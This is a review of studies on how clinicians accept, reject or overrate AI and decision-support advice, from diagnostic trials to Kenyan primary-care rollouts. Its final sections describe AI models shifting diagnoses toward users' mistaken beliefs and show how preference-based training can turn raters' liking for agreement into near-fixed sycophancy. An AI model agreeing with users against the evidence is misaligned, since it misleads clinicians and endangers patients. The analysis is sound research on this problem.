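The physicians in Xu's study deferred more to suggestions they saw first. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) report nearly the reverse in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*. Their assistant, PULSE, proposes diagnoses, searches the medical literature and then refines its answer. In a test on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists working alone.

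Five of the junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then reconsidered them after reading PULSE's output. They corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors. This rate understates how often they adopted correct advice, because it includes errors in cases where PULSE was also wrong. PULSE was right in 47 cases, and each doctor's final diagnosis was wrong in only 4 to 10 of those, so these doctors rejected little of its correct advice.

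Huang and colleagues also calculated a misleading rate, the share of a doctor's initially correct diagnoses that the doctor changed to wrong ones. They plot the rates without stating the values, but report that for every doctor the corrections outweighed the harmful changes.

In the 35 cases that PULSE got wrong, no doctor ended with the right diagnosis in more than three. The cases were hard, so the doctors may have had few right answers to begin with, but they may also have abandoned some after reading PULSE's output.

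Another six doctors (three junior specialists and three residents) had PULSE's output from the start. They were about as accurate as the first five, but their diagnoses agreed with PULSE's less often. Huang and colleagues conclude that late advice sways doctors toward the assistant's diagnoses more than early advice does.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Assistant first or doctor first | Similar total scores; assistant first was better for final diagnosis and next steps |
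| Xu and colleagues | AI suggestion before or after the person's own judgment | More deference when it came before |
| Huang and colleagues | PULSE from the start or after the doctor's own diagnosis | Closer agreement when it came after |

Huang's evidence on order is the weakest of the three, because it compares 11 doctors in two groups with different levels of experience. Everett's result is compatible with Xu's, because the assistant in Everett's trial scored higher than unaided physicians. If physicians deferred to it more when it came first, their scores should have risen, whereas the same deference to a less accurate assistant would have lowered them.

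### Correct advice that doctors still reject

Bokov and colleagues summarise meta-analyses from 2026 in which doctors with a language model did better on average than doctors without one on several measures of diagnosis. The near-zero gain in Goh's trial therefore doesn't represent the research since then. However, the results vary widely, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

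Doctors still discard some correct advice even when it comes with reasons. In Chanda's study, physicians kept 61 wrong answers after seeing CORA's correct answer and its sources. In 28 of those cases, the physician had just judged that a source supported CORA's answer, so weak evidence can't easily explain the refusal.

If physicians had followed CORA in all 219 disagreements in the table, they would have been right in 171, but they were right in only 141. On average they gave its advice too little weight, as the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment did with AI predictions, although they also accepted 17 of its wrong answers. Some caution toward an unfamiliar assistant was reasonable, because nobody had told them how accurate CORA was and they never learned whether their decisions were right.

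The downside of that caution depends on how accurate the assistant is. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could host itself, and answered about 87% of the eligible questions correctly. With GPT-5 instead, it answered 93% correctly. If physicians kept their own answers just as often with the more accurate model, a larger share of the advice they rejected would be right.

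## What happens to contradicting advice in working clinics

Most participants in the trials of language-model assistants worked from written cases, so they had little information about the patient that the assistant lacked. In a clinic, the clinician has also examined the patient, has others waiting, and is responsible if the decision is wrong. Researchers who study real care can see what happens to advice under these conditions, but they seldom know whether the clinician or the software was right.

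### Consulting the software after the decision

In *Feasibility and impact of a computerised clinical decision support system*, Johnson, Evans and colleagues (2015) studied English hospital clinics that assess suspected angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries). Clinicians entered the patient's risk factors and type of pain into a program, which estimated the chance of heart disease and recommended tests and drugs. Its advice on tests was based mainly on new guidance from NICE.

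The researchers observed 40 consultations at one hospital trust, half of them with specialist nurses and the rest with cardiologists and physiologists. Clinicians disagreed with the program's advice on tests in almost half of these cases, and they kept their own decision every time. In two-thirds of the cases, they consulted the program only after they had told the patient the decision and the patient had left.

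Johnson and colleagues describe this as using the program for "decision feedback" instead of "decision support". The clinicians compared its advice with decisions they had already made, rather than consulting it while still deciding, and they mainly valued it as reassurance. Consulting the program late may have been a sign that they didn't want its advice, but it would also have made the advice harder to follow, because a clinician who changed her mind would have had to contact the patient again.

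Clinicians used the program for 154 of 179 patients (86%), but their decisions on whether to order a test matched its advice about as often as before it was introduced. Decisions matched in 75% of cases after its introduction, compared with 74% among 106 earlier patients, for whom the researchers worked out what the program would have recommended. Where its advice was to test, the share of patients tested rose from 50% to 59%, but with such small groups this could be chance.

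The 75% match is compatible with disagreement in almost half of the observed cases, because any heart test within six months counted as a match, even if the program had recommended a different one. Clinicians often chose another test because the hospital didn't offer the recommended scan or had a long waiting list for it. In those cases, they may not have disagreed with the program about the patient.

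Some disagreements arose from how clinicians described the pain to the program, which required them to label it as typical of angina, atypical or non-anginal. Some entered "atypical" even though they said they were sure the heart wasn't the cause, and the program then recommended tests they considered unnecessary. Others chose their answers to get the recommendation they wanted, which would have counted as agreement. The researchers concluded that the program wasn't workable in its current form and dropped their plans for a larger trial.

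### Five years of AI for blood clots in the lung

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied an AI system that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots that block an artery in the lung. An American health system introduced the system at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with an image of the suspicious area.

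The researchers compared the AI's result with the diagnosis in the radiologist's signed report. They had no record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the alert, so they could count only the disagreements that remained in the final report.

For every 1,000 scans, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in about 89, and neither found one in 878. In 17 scans only the AI found a clot, and in 16 only the radiologist did. Radiologists therefore rejected about 16% of the AI's positive results but only 2% of its negative ones. The number of disagreements is almost the same in each direction, and the rates differ mainly because the AI gives about eight times as many negative results as positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, however, conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily.

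Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that the AI was usually right, or they may have become less critical of it (automation bias), and the data can't distinguish the two. Staff turnover may also explain part of the fall, since the average radiologist appears in the data for only 1.7 years. Radiologists diagnosed a clot on almost the same share of scans before the AI was introduced (10.1%) as after (10.3%).

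Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results and others almost none. The most sceptical 5% rejected at least 65% in the first year, 30% by year two and 50% by year five. Women rejected 12% on average and men 18%. Years of experience made no clear difference.

Chance accounts for some of this variation. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month while the AI was in use, so they saw about seven positive results a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting each result, about 30% would reject none of the seven and 9% would reject three or more.

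Similar rejection rates can also come from opposite habits. The AI's software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image in an alert, a rough measure of whether they inspected it. Radiologists who did this for 8% of alerts and those who did it for 45% had the same rate of agreement with positive results, 81%, compared with 91% among those who did it for about a quarter of alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged group bypassed the alerts and the most engaged group examined them critically.

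### What later scans reveal about who was right

The AI had analysed the first scans of 35,896 patients, 1,375 of whom had another scan within 30 days. Few of these had been the subject of a disagreement. The table gives the results for those patients, with numbers calculated from the published percentages.

| Who found a clot on the first scan | Patients rescanned | Second scan: neither found a clot | Second scan: both found a clot | Second scan: only the radiologist found a clot |
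|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist | 48 | 26 (54%) | 7 (15%) | 15 (31%) |
| Only the AI | 26 | 17 (65%) | 8 (31%) | 1 (4%) |

When only the AI had found a clot on the first scan, no patient had the same disagreement on the second. In 17 of the 26 cases, this was because the AI's result changed, not the radiologist's. In eight others, both found a clot on the second scan. The radiologist may have missed it on the first scan, or it may have formed since.

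Some of the positive AI results that radiologists rejected were probably correct. Among patients who were scanned again, 35% of those with a rejected positive result had a clot on the second scan. Of those whose first scan both the radiologist and the AI had considered clear, at most 13% had a clot on the second, according to either reader. The patients with rejected results may also have been at higher risk of a new clot.

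When only the radiologist had found a clot on the first scan, neither the radiologist nor the AI found one on the second in just over half of cases. The first diagnosis may still have been right, because a clot can clear within a month, especially with treatment. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of cases. Radiologists who had overruled a negative AI result still saw a clot on the second scan in 22 of 48 cases (46%), so these diagnoses seem to have held up about as well as the ones the AI had agreed with. However, in 15 of those 22 cases the only evidence is again a radiologist's opinion, possibly formed after reading the earlier report.

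These results can't give an error rate for either side because more than 90% of the patients in each group had no second scan, and doctors presumably rescanned the patients they were still worried about.

### An AI safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, designed a tool to give advice before the clinician had finished deciding. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the tool, AI Consult, which sends the visit record to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as the clinician completes each part. The model responds with one of three warning levels:

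- **Green:** no concerns.
- **Yellow:** moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose whether to read.
- **Red:** a safety-critical concern, shown in a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing.

After acknowledging a red warning, she can still leave her decision as it is.

Penda had first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back. This supports the idea that late advice in the English chest-pain clinics was harder to follow.

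OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and writing. It also selected the 108 physicians who judged the quality of care, though the raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool or what the study was about.

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The two groups saw 39,579 patients between January and April 2025. The tool ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. To measure how clinicians responded, the researchers mainly used the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last output on at least one part of the record was red.

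At first, the "left in red" rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the warnings had little effect. Penda reviewed the red warnings, considered them generally good, and in March began coaching clinicians to act on them. Colleagues who used the tool well gave weekly advice, and Penda showed each clinician how her rate compared with those of her peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

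Coaching probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. In the first month, the system was slow and red warnings weren't reliably visible, so clinicians may never have seen some of the warnings they appeared to ignore. Penda fixed these faults around the time the coaching began.

The physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They found errors less often when the clinician had the tool, and the table shows by how much.

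| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

These relative reductions correspond, in the second period, to diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits instead of 35%, and treatment errors in about 49% instead of 57%. Part of the improvement may be in documentation, because the physicians judged care from the clinicians' notes and the tool encouraged longer notes. The physicians also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors (kappa 0.22 to 0.29).

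Physicians found a diagnostic error they considered clinically meaningful in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red and 21% of those where it was left in green. The red warnings were therefore informative, but more than half of the diagnoses left in red had no such error. For the choice of tests, error rates were 29% for red and 31% for green, so the colour was useless as a guide. Coaching clinicians to clear red warnings could therefore lead them to follow bad advice as well as good.

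### The randomized trial that followed

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested essentially the same tool at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and the main analysis covered 9,347 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research.

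The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't demonstrate a benefit, though a modest one remains possible.

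The study's most direct evidence on contradicting advice comes from a review of 1,000 red warnings by six Kenyan family physicians. They considered 918 of the warnings definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 fully and 573 partly, and did not follow the other 232. At least 150 of those 232 must have been warnings the reviewers considered safe and appropriate, because only 82 of the 1,000 were not rated that way.

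The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice outright only 232 times, so the reviewers must also have objected to many cases in which clinicians followed it only in part. A log that recorded each warning as either accepted or overridden would not show these partial responses.

Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial used no incentives to encourage clinicians to follow the advice. The studies measured different outcomes, so coaching doesn't necessarily explain the difference between their main results. Both found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes, and neither found a significant improvement in how patients fared. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in its comparison group had probably used the tool and learned from it.

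The trial's two-week follow-up could miss some important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi heard an abnormal sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credits AI Consult and says she would otherwise have sent the child home. A child with an undetected heart defect might have no further trouble within 14 days, and the trial would then have recorded the visit as a success.

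### Whether acceptance grows with experience

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), who later interviewed Australian junior doctors about alert fatigue, looked separately at early, mid-term and sustained use in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, because previous reviews had paid little attention to how use changes over time. According to the summary *Understanding Clinicians Engagement with CDS Systems*, clinicians at first worry about whether the software is easy to use and fits their work. Later, their use depends more on workplace culture and on how they have adapted the software to their own habits.

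A short study may therefore measure problems that clinicians would get used to or designers could fix. Johnson and colleagues observed the chest-pain program in its first four months, when the guidance behind it was also new. An experiment of a few sessions, such as Agarwal's with radiologists, can't show how clinicians would respond after years of experience with an AI system.

Experience doesn't consistently make clinicians more receptive. Radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's positive results after the first year, but doctors in Seoul overrode more drug alerts over time. At Penda, the 10% of clinicians with the highest "left in red" rates got worse again towards the end of the coaching period, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had disengaged.

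The Kenyan records also suggest that clinicians can learn from a tool in a way that a count of accepted warnings would not measure. The share of visits in which the model's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Clinicians had apparently begun to avoid some mistakes before the tool could point them out. But they may also have learned what to write to avoid a red warning, and it is impossible to distinguish this from better care using the model's responses alone.

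### Poor advice, private information and reluctance

A clinician may keep her decision because the advice is poor, because she has information the software lacks, or because she is reluctant to be corrected. All three reasons probably applied in these clinics.

One Penda clinician complained that AI Consult gave a red warning for injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. Advice can also be medically sound but impractical. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating physicians, at much higher projected cost. It also cites a study in which physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI.

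The chest-pain clinicians had information that the program did not use, including the patient's family history and the results of a treadmill test. But NICE had advised against using the treadmill test to diagnose angina, and the clinicians acknowledged its limits. A clinician who overruled the program because of that test may have been giving weak evidence too much weight. The same clinicians broadly agreed that technology should not drive clinical decisions. This belief could lead them to reject even good advice, but clinicians who hold it could also consider the advice and find it wrong.

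Asking independent doctors to judge the decision solves only part of the problem. The physicians who rated care for Korom and colleagues read the clinicians' notes, as the model had. If a clinician withheld an antibiotic because a child looked well but didn't write that down, the raters and the model could both conclude that she had made a mistake, because both lacked the same information. Such reviews are therefore likely to be biased in favour of the software.

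In other cases, the clinician may not have known about the advice. During the first month at Penda, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after AI Consult issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and a further check of the child's breathing. Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged warnings, so the investigators couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen them.

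To separate the explanations, researchers would need to record the clinician's decision and reasons before the advice appeared, then confirm that she read it. A second clinician would also need to examine the patient without seeing the advice, the only way to check information missing from the notes. None of these studies did this. Random assignment, as at Penda, can show whether a tool improves care on average, but not why a clinician kept a particular decision.

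## Whether clinicians rate advice higher when it agrees with them

A clinician's decision shows only whether she followed the advice, so researchers also ask clinicians how much they trust a tool or how useful they found its answer. These ratings can reveal an agreement effect, in which users trust advice more, rate it higher or accept it more often because it matches their initial judgment. The few studies that have looked for this effect have found it, but it is harder to interpret because agreement is often a good reason to trust advice.

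### Mental-health triage and police work

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, tested whether mental-health professionals and psychology students favor AI advice that agrees with them. The participants, who knew assessment and triage procedures well, read a case description and made a preliminary diagnosis. They then saw a recommendation from a mock AI system that either matched their diagnosis or conflicted with it. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched.

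Trust is the more informative of these two measures, because participants would accept matching advice more often even if the advice influenced no one. A participant who ignored the AI completely would accept every recommendation that matched her own judgment and none that conflicted with it.

Participants who claimed more expertise were also more sceptical of advice that differed from their own judgment. Claimed expertise doesn't measure skill, so these participants may only have been more confident. The experiment probably took place online, because Prolific, a company that recruits people for internet studies, lists it on its page *Confirmation Bias* among research that used its panel.

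Bashkirova and Krpan conclude that practitioners might catch an AI's mistakes, but that an AI designed to correct practitioners' biases might have little success. Both conclusions follow from practitioners' tendency to favour advice that fits their first diagnosis. This helps protect them from an AI's mistakes when that diagnosis is right, but makes a wrong diagnosis harder to correct.

The effect also appears outside health care. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers a mock system that recommended how to fence off the area around a crime. Each officer worked through three written cases, for a total of 294 observations. The researchers varied whether the recommendation matched the officers' professional judgment and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their judgment.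 Explanations did not affect their trust.

Selten and colleagues designed the experiment to decide between automation bias and confirmation bias, and they concluded in favour of confirmation bias. But a recent experiment with lay people suggests that people can show both at once.

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 81 people chose one of three diagnoses for a written case and rated their confidence. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation and answered again. When the AI contradicted them, they changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials. Their confidence rose when the AI agreed with them but barely changed when it contradicted them. The researchers had scripted the recommendations and counted no answer as correct, so the experiment can't show whether people were right to change their diagnosis.

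### Agreement as reassurance

Doctors describe something similar when they talk through their decisions. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), 25 doctors training in intensive care thought aloud while planning treatment for four patients with sepsis. For three of the patients, they had information from an AI system that searched past records for the 100 most similar patients. Depending on the version, the system showed the patient's risk of death or of needing a further drug, what other clinicians had done, unusual features of the case, or a recommended treatment.

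Doctors who agreed with the system most often did so because it matched a plan or assessment they already had. One said it gave her "a little reassurance" to see that her inclination was common practice, and another spoke of "an extra level of confidence". The researchers counted only cases in which the information seemed to have influenced the doctor. In many others, doctors said they agreed with the AI but denied that it had affected their decision.

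Doctors very often rejected plans they disagreed with. They rarely adopted information that conflicted with their first assessment, and did so only after something surprising had led them to reassess the case themselves. In an earlier sepsis study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the AI never meaningfully influenced the decisions of seven clinicians. If they discussed its recommendation at all, they tended to criticise it and keep their own assessment.

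Adam Rodman, a co-author of Goh's trial of GPT-4, has said in the press that doctors loved the chatbot when it agreed with them, but this is his impression and not a result of the trial.

The intensive-care doctors also wanted more than agreement from the AI. One wanted it to predict what the doctor was going to do and remove the options that didn't fit. But a senior clinician whom Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed separately wanted a tool that would interrupt doctors' habitual thinking and make them pause. Doctors wanted confirmation for decisions that guidelines already settle, but for complex patients they wanted evidence they didn't have, such as how similar patients had fared under each treatment.

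Some doctors also changed their plans when the software suggested an option without contradicting them. For one patient, every version of the AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those 12 gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't establish whether diuretics were the right choice, but doctors may accept a new idea more easily when it isn't presented as a correction.

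Clinicians can agree with an AI's diagnosis but have different reasons for it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reports an experiment that compared clinicians' explanations with the AI's for 871 images on which both had given the same diagnosis. Clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when the explanations overlapped, but the correlation was 0.087, so overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

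### Agreement as evidence of accuracy

Even a clinician who reasoned perfectly would trust advice more when it agreed with them, so these results don't by themselves show bias. Suppose there are two possible answers for each patient, a clinician is right for 80% of patients and an AI for 85%, and their errors are independent. For 100 patients, the expected results are as follows.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
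|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 68 | 17 |
| **AI wrong** | 12 | 3 |

The clinician and the AI agree on 71 of the 100 patients, and their shared answer is correct for 68 of those (96%). On the other 29, the AI is correct for 17 (59%). The clinician therefore has good reason to trust the AI's answer much more when it matches hers. With more than two possible answers, agreement would be even stronger evidence, because when both were wrong they would often choose different wrong answers.

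When the clinician and the AI disagree, the AI is still right more often, by 17 patients to 12, so lower trust doesn't justify rejecting its advice. A clinician who always switched to the AI's answer would be right 85 times in 100, compared with 80 if she always kept her own.

Agreement is also evidence of how accurate the system is overall. Suppose a clinician thinks a new AI is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 60% of the time. If it agrees with her about one patient, the chance that it is the 90% system rises from 50% to 57%, and if it disagrees, the chance falls to 37%. Because she is usually right, a system that often contradicts her is more likely to be a poor one.

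The same reasoning could explain why the self-described experts in Bashkirova and Krpan's experiment were more sceptical. The table shows how often the AI, still right 85% of the time overall, would be right when it disagreed with clinicians of different ability.

| Clinician's accuracy | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 60% | 79% |
| 80% | 59% |
| 95% | 23% |

A clinician who is right 95% of the time should usually reject this AI's advice when it contradicts them, while one who is right 60% of the time should usually take it. Scepticism is therefore reasonable in clinicians with real expertise but a mistake in those who only feel like experts.

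A gap in trust between agreeing and conflicting advice therefore shows bias only if it is larger than the difference in accuracy warrants. Neither the triage experiment nor the police experiment was designed to measure this. Behaviour provides stronger evidence of bias. For example, Chanda's dermatology physicians kept many wrong answers although CORA was right in most of their disagreements.

Another test is how much the advice changes a clinician's confidence. In the worked case, the clinician begins 80% sure of her answer. Agreement should raise this to 96%, and disagreement should lower it to 41%. The fall is larger than the rise because she should expect agreement when both she and the AI are usually right, and an expected result is less informative than a surprising one.

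Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could adjust a wager on their own judgment after seeing a partner's. Agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered it. This suggests a real bias, though the partners were human and the participants weren't doctors.

The confidence ratings in Röthlingshöfer's own experiment are harder to interpret, because many participants had switched to the AI's diagnosis before they rated their confidence again. Someone who was 50% sure at first and believed the AI was right 90% of the time could reasonably switch and become more confident. Others should have become less confident, so an average change near zero could be a mix of increases and decreases.

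### When both make the same mistake

The 96% figure depends on errors being independent, which they often aren't. A clinician and an AI may both find the same patients difficult, a possibility that Agarwal's radiologists appeared to overlook. The next table keeps both accuracies the same and changes only how many of the AI's 15 errors the clinician also makes.

| AI errors that the clinician shares | Cases where they agree | Agreed answer is right | Cases where they disagree | AI is right |
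|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 15 (independent) | 71 | 68 (96%) | 29 | 17 (59%) |
| 10 of 15 | 85 | 75 (88%) | 15 | 10 (67%) |
| 15 of 15 | 95 | 80 (84%) | 5 | 5 (100%) |

As the two share more errors, agreement becomes weaker evidence. In the bottom row, agreement raises the chance that the clinician is right only from 80% to 84%. If she still takes it to mean that she is almost certainly right, she will stop looking for other explanations in 15 cases where both are wrong.

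When the AI and the clinician disagree less often, each disagreement is a better reason for her to switch to the AI's answer. The AI is right about five more patients in 100 than she is, and this advantage must come from the cases where they disagree, since they are right or wrong together in all the others. With fewer disagreements, those five patients are a larger share of them. If the clinician were more accurate, the same arithmetic would favour keeping her own answer.

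Some systems are almost certain to share errors with the clinicians who use them. The display that showed intensive-care doctors what other clinicians had done drew on records from a single medical centre. If doctors there commonly made a certain mistake, the display would reassure a doctor inclined to make it too. It would show her that her plan was common, which is weaker evidence for the plan than good patient outcomes would be.

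An AI given the clinician's opinion first may also produce a less independent diagnosis, as seems to have happened with Everett's assistant. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) reports a test in which nine models diagnosed cases while a patient pressed a mistaken belief over three turns. On average, the models changed their leading diagnosis to the patient's belief in 23.2% of cases, and in 32.1% when the belief was close to the right diagnosis.

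The beliefs in this test came from patients, and a model might treat a doctor's opinion differently. If it did defer to doctors, its agreement would be a less reliable sign that they were right. Suppose the AI in the original case receives the clinician's opinion first and switches to it in half of the 29 disagreements, regardless of who is right. The two would then agree on 85 or 86 patients in 100, and the agreed answer would be right for 74 of them, or 87% instead of 96%.

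### What satisfaction scores leave out

Outside experiments, researchers usually ask clinicians for an overall opinion of decision support and don't record whether the advice matched the clinician's own view. For *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (2006), Sittig, Krall and colleagues sent questionnaires to all 225 physicians providing adult primary care at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, an American health plan, and 110 replied. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), they gave an average of about 3.5 both to the statement that decision support helped them take better care of patients and to the statement that it was worth the time it took.

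Physicians were this positive even though, according to Sittig and colleagues, they did not explicitly follow most of the suggestions, and 61% would have reduced the number of alerts. A clinician can evidently value a system whose advice she often rejects, for instance because it occasionally reminds her of something she had forgotten. We therefore can't infer from high satisfaction that clinicians accept contradiction, or from a high override rate that they dislike the software.

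The survey also defined decision support broadly, counting order templates, summaries of test results and online reference works as well as alerts. A physician who liked looking up drugs but hated being interrupted by alerts might still have given a good overall score. The scores therefore don't separate physicians' views of advice that contradicted them from their views of information they had asked for.

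Such opinions can still change the software. When the researchers asked physicians which single alert they would turn off, the most common answers were reminders about preventive and routine care, such as vaccines or diabetes tests. Partly because of the survey, the organisation temporarily switched off all such reminders, reviewed their rules and introduced revised versions. The physicians' answers justified a review, but they couldn't show which reminders had been wrong.

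Satisfaction with chatbots is no better a guide to quality. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians at an Israeli hospital to put 25 questions about real patients to GPT-4o and o1, two older general models from OpenAI, and to OpenEvidence, a product built for medicine. For another 25 questions, the physicians rated four unlabelled answers, three from these tools and one by a human researcher. The tools' median score was 4 out of 5, whether or not the physicians knew the source.

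About 65% of the works that o1 cited did not exist, while all the works that OpenEvidence cited did. This did not make physicians more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Across all the tools, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to the quality or relevance of the sources.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest that automation bias may explain this. A simpler possibility is that the physicians didn't look up the citations. The questionnaire had eight items, on matters such as clarity, length, relevance and time saved, but none was about sources. The researchers didn't assess whether the answers were medically correct or ask physicians for their own answers beforehand, so the scores can't be used to tell whether physicians preferred correct answers, agreeable ones or well-written ones. With only five raters, one generous or harsh physician could also shift the results a lot.

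Physicians' ratings are related to quality, though. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the skin-diagnosis experiments, had 37 physicians score and rank analyses of nine cases, some written by doctors and others by language models. The researchers combined the scores and rankings into a measure of how capable each model seemed. Models that did better on standard medical tests seemed more capable to physicians, but the gains became smaller as test results improved. Ratings may therefore be more useful for telling poor models from good ones than for comparing good models.

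In some studies, agreement is part of the rating. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* describes an experiment in which psychiatrists rated how much they agreed with each treatment recommendation and how confident they were that it was right for the patient. A recommendation that corrects a psychiatrist's mistake without persuading her will get a low score on both.

### The missing experiment

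There seems to be no published study in which practising physicians rate a real assistant's answers, with accuracy held fixed and only agreement with the physician's own answer varied. Bashkirova and Krpan varied agreement, but used a mock system, and some of their participants were students. The physicians in Ben Shitrit's study used real assistants, but the researchers measured neither agreement nor accuracy.

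*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* comes close to testing whether clinicians rate advice higher when it agrees with them. The advice was always correct, and physicians rated how useful and trustworthy it was and whether they would consult its source again. But they gave their final diagnosis by saying whether they agreed with the advice, so their answers don't distinguish physicians who already held the right view from those the advice had persuaded.

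A better experiment would have each physician commit to a diagnosis, then see an assistant's answer and rate it. The researchers would need enough right and wrong answers that agree with the physician, and enough of both that disagree. They could then compare, for example, how physicians rate the same correct answer when it confirms their diagnosis and when it corrects them. If physicians were told how accurate the assistant is and how often it makes the same mistakes as they do, the researchers could also calculate how much more it is reasonable for physicians to trust answers that agree with them.

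The design would also separate the agreement effect from a general dislike of AI. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM*, guidance for the National Health Service, lists confirmation bias separately from "aversion bias", in which a clinician dismisses AI predictions whether or not they match her judgment. Aversion would lower the ratings of all answers, while an agreement effect would widen the gap in ratings between answers that match the clinician's judgment and answers that conflict with it.

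Even physicians who passed this test would give higher ratings to answers that agreed with them. Suppose the clinician in the original worked case rates each answer from 0 to 100 by how likely she thinks it is to be right, and her estimates are perfect. She would give 96 to an answer that repeated her mistake and 59 to one that corrected it. If a company trained its assistant on her ratings, the training would reward agreement even though she had reasoned correctly about every answer.

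## How ratings can train an assistant to agree

A doctor's high rating for an agreeable answer affects other users only if the company trains its assistant on such ratings. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps:

1. **Comparison:** the assistant writes two or more answers to the same question, and a person chooses the best one. The person may be the user or someone hired for the job, such as a physician.
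2. **Reward model:** the company trains a second model on these choices, which are called preference data. This model learns to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them.
3. **Adjustment:** the company trains the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for departing from the starting model limits the change.

None of these steps checks whether an answer is correct. Accuracy counts only if raters notice and prefer it, unless the company adds a separate reward for it.

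### A worked example

Suppose a doctor tells an assistant her mistaken diagnosis, and it can either agree or correct her. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. A widely used kind of reward model, known as Bradley-Terry, turns this preference into a gap between the two answers' scores:

reward gap = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.405

In the ideal case, training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

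odds after training = odds before training × e^(reward gap ÷ penalty weight)

A smaller penalty weight lets the assistant move further from its starting point. With a weight of 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e^4.05, or about 58. If the assistant originally agreed 20% of the time, its odds were 1 to 4. They are now about 14 to 1, so it agrees 94% of the time.

| Comparisons won by the agreeing answer | Agreement after training, penalty weight 1 | Agreement after training, penalty weight 0.1 |
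|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 94% |

With a weak penalty, training turns a modest preference among raters into a nearly fixed behaviour in the assistant. In the top row, for example, raters favour correction over agreement by 60 to 40, and training almost eliminates agreement.

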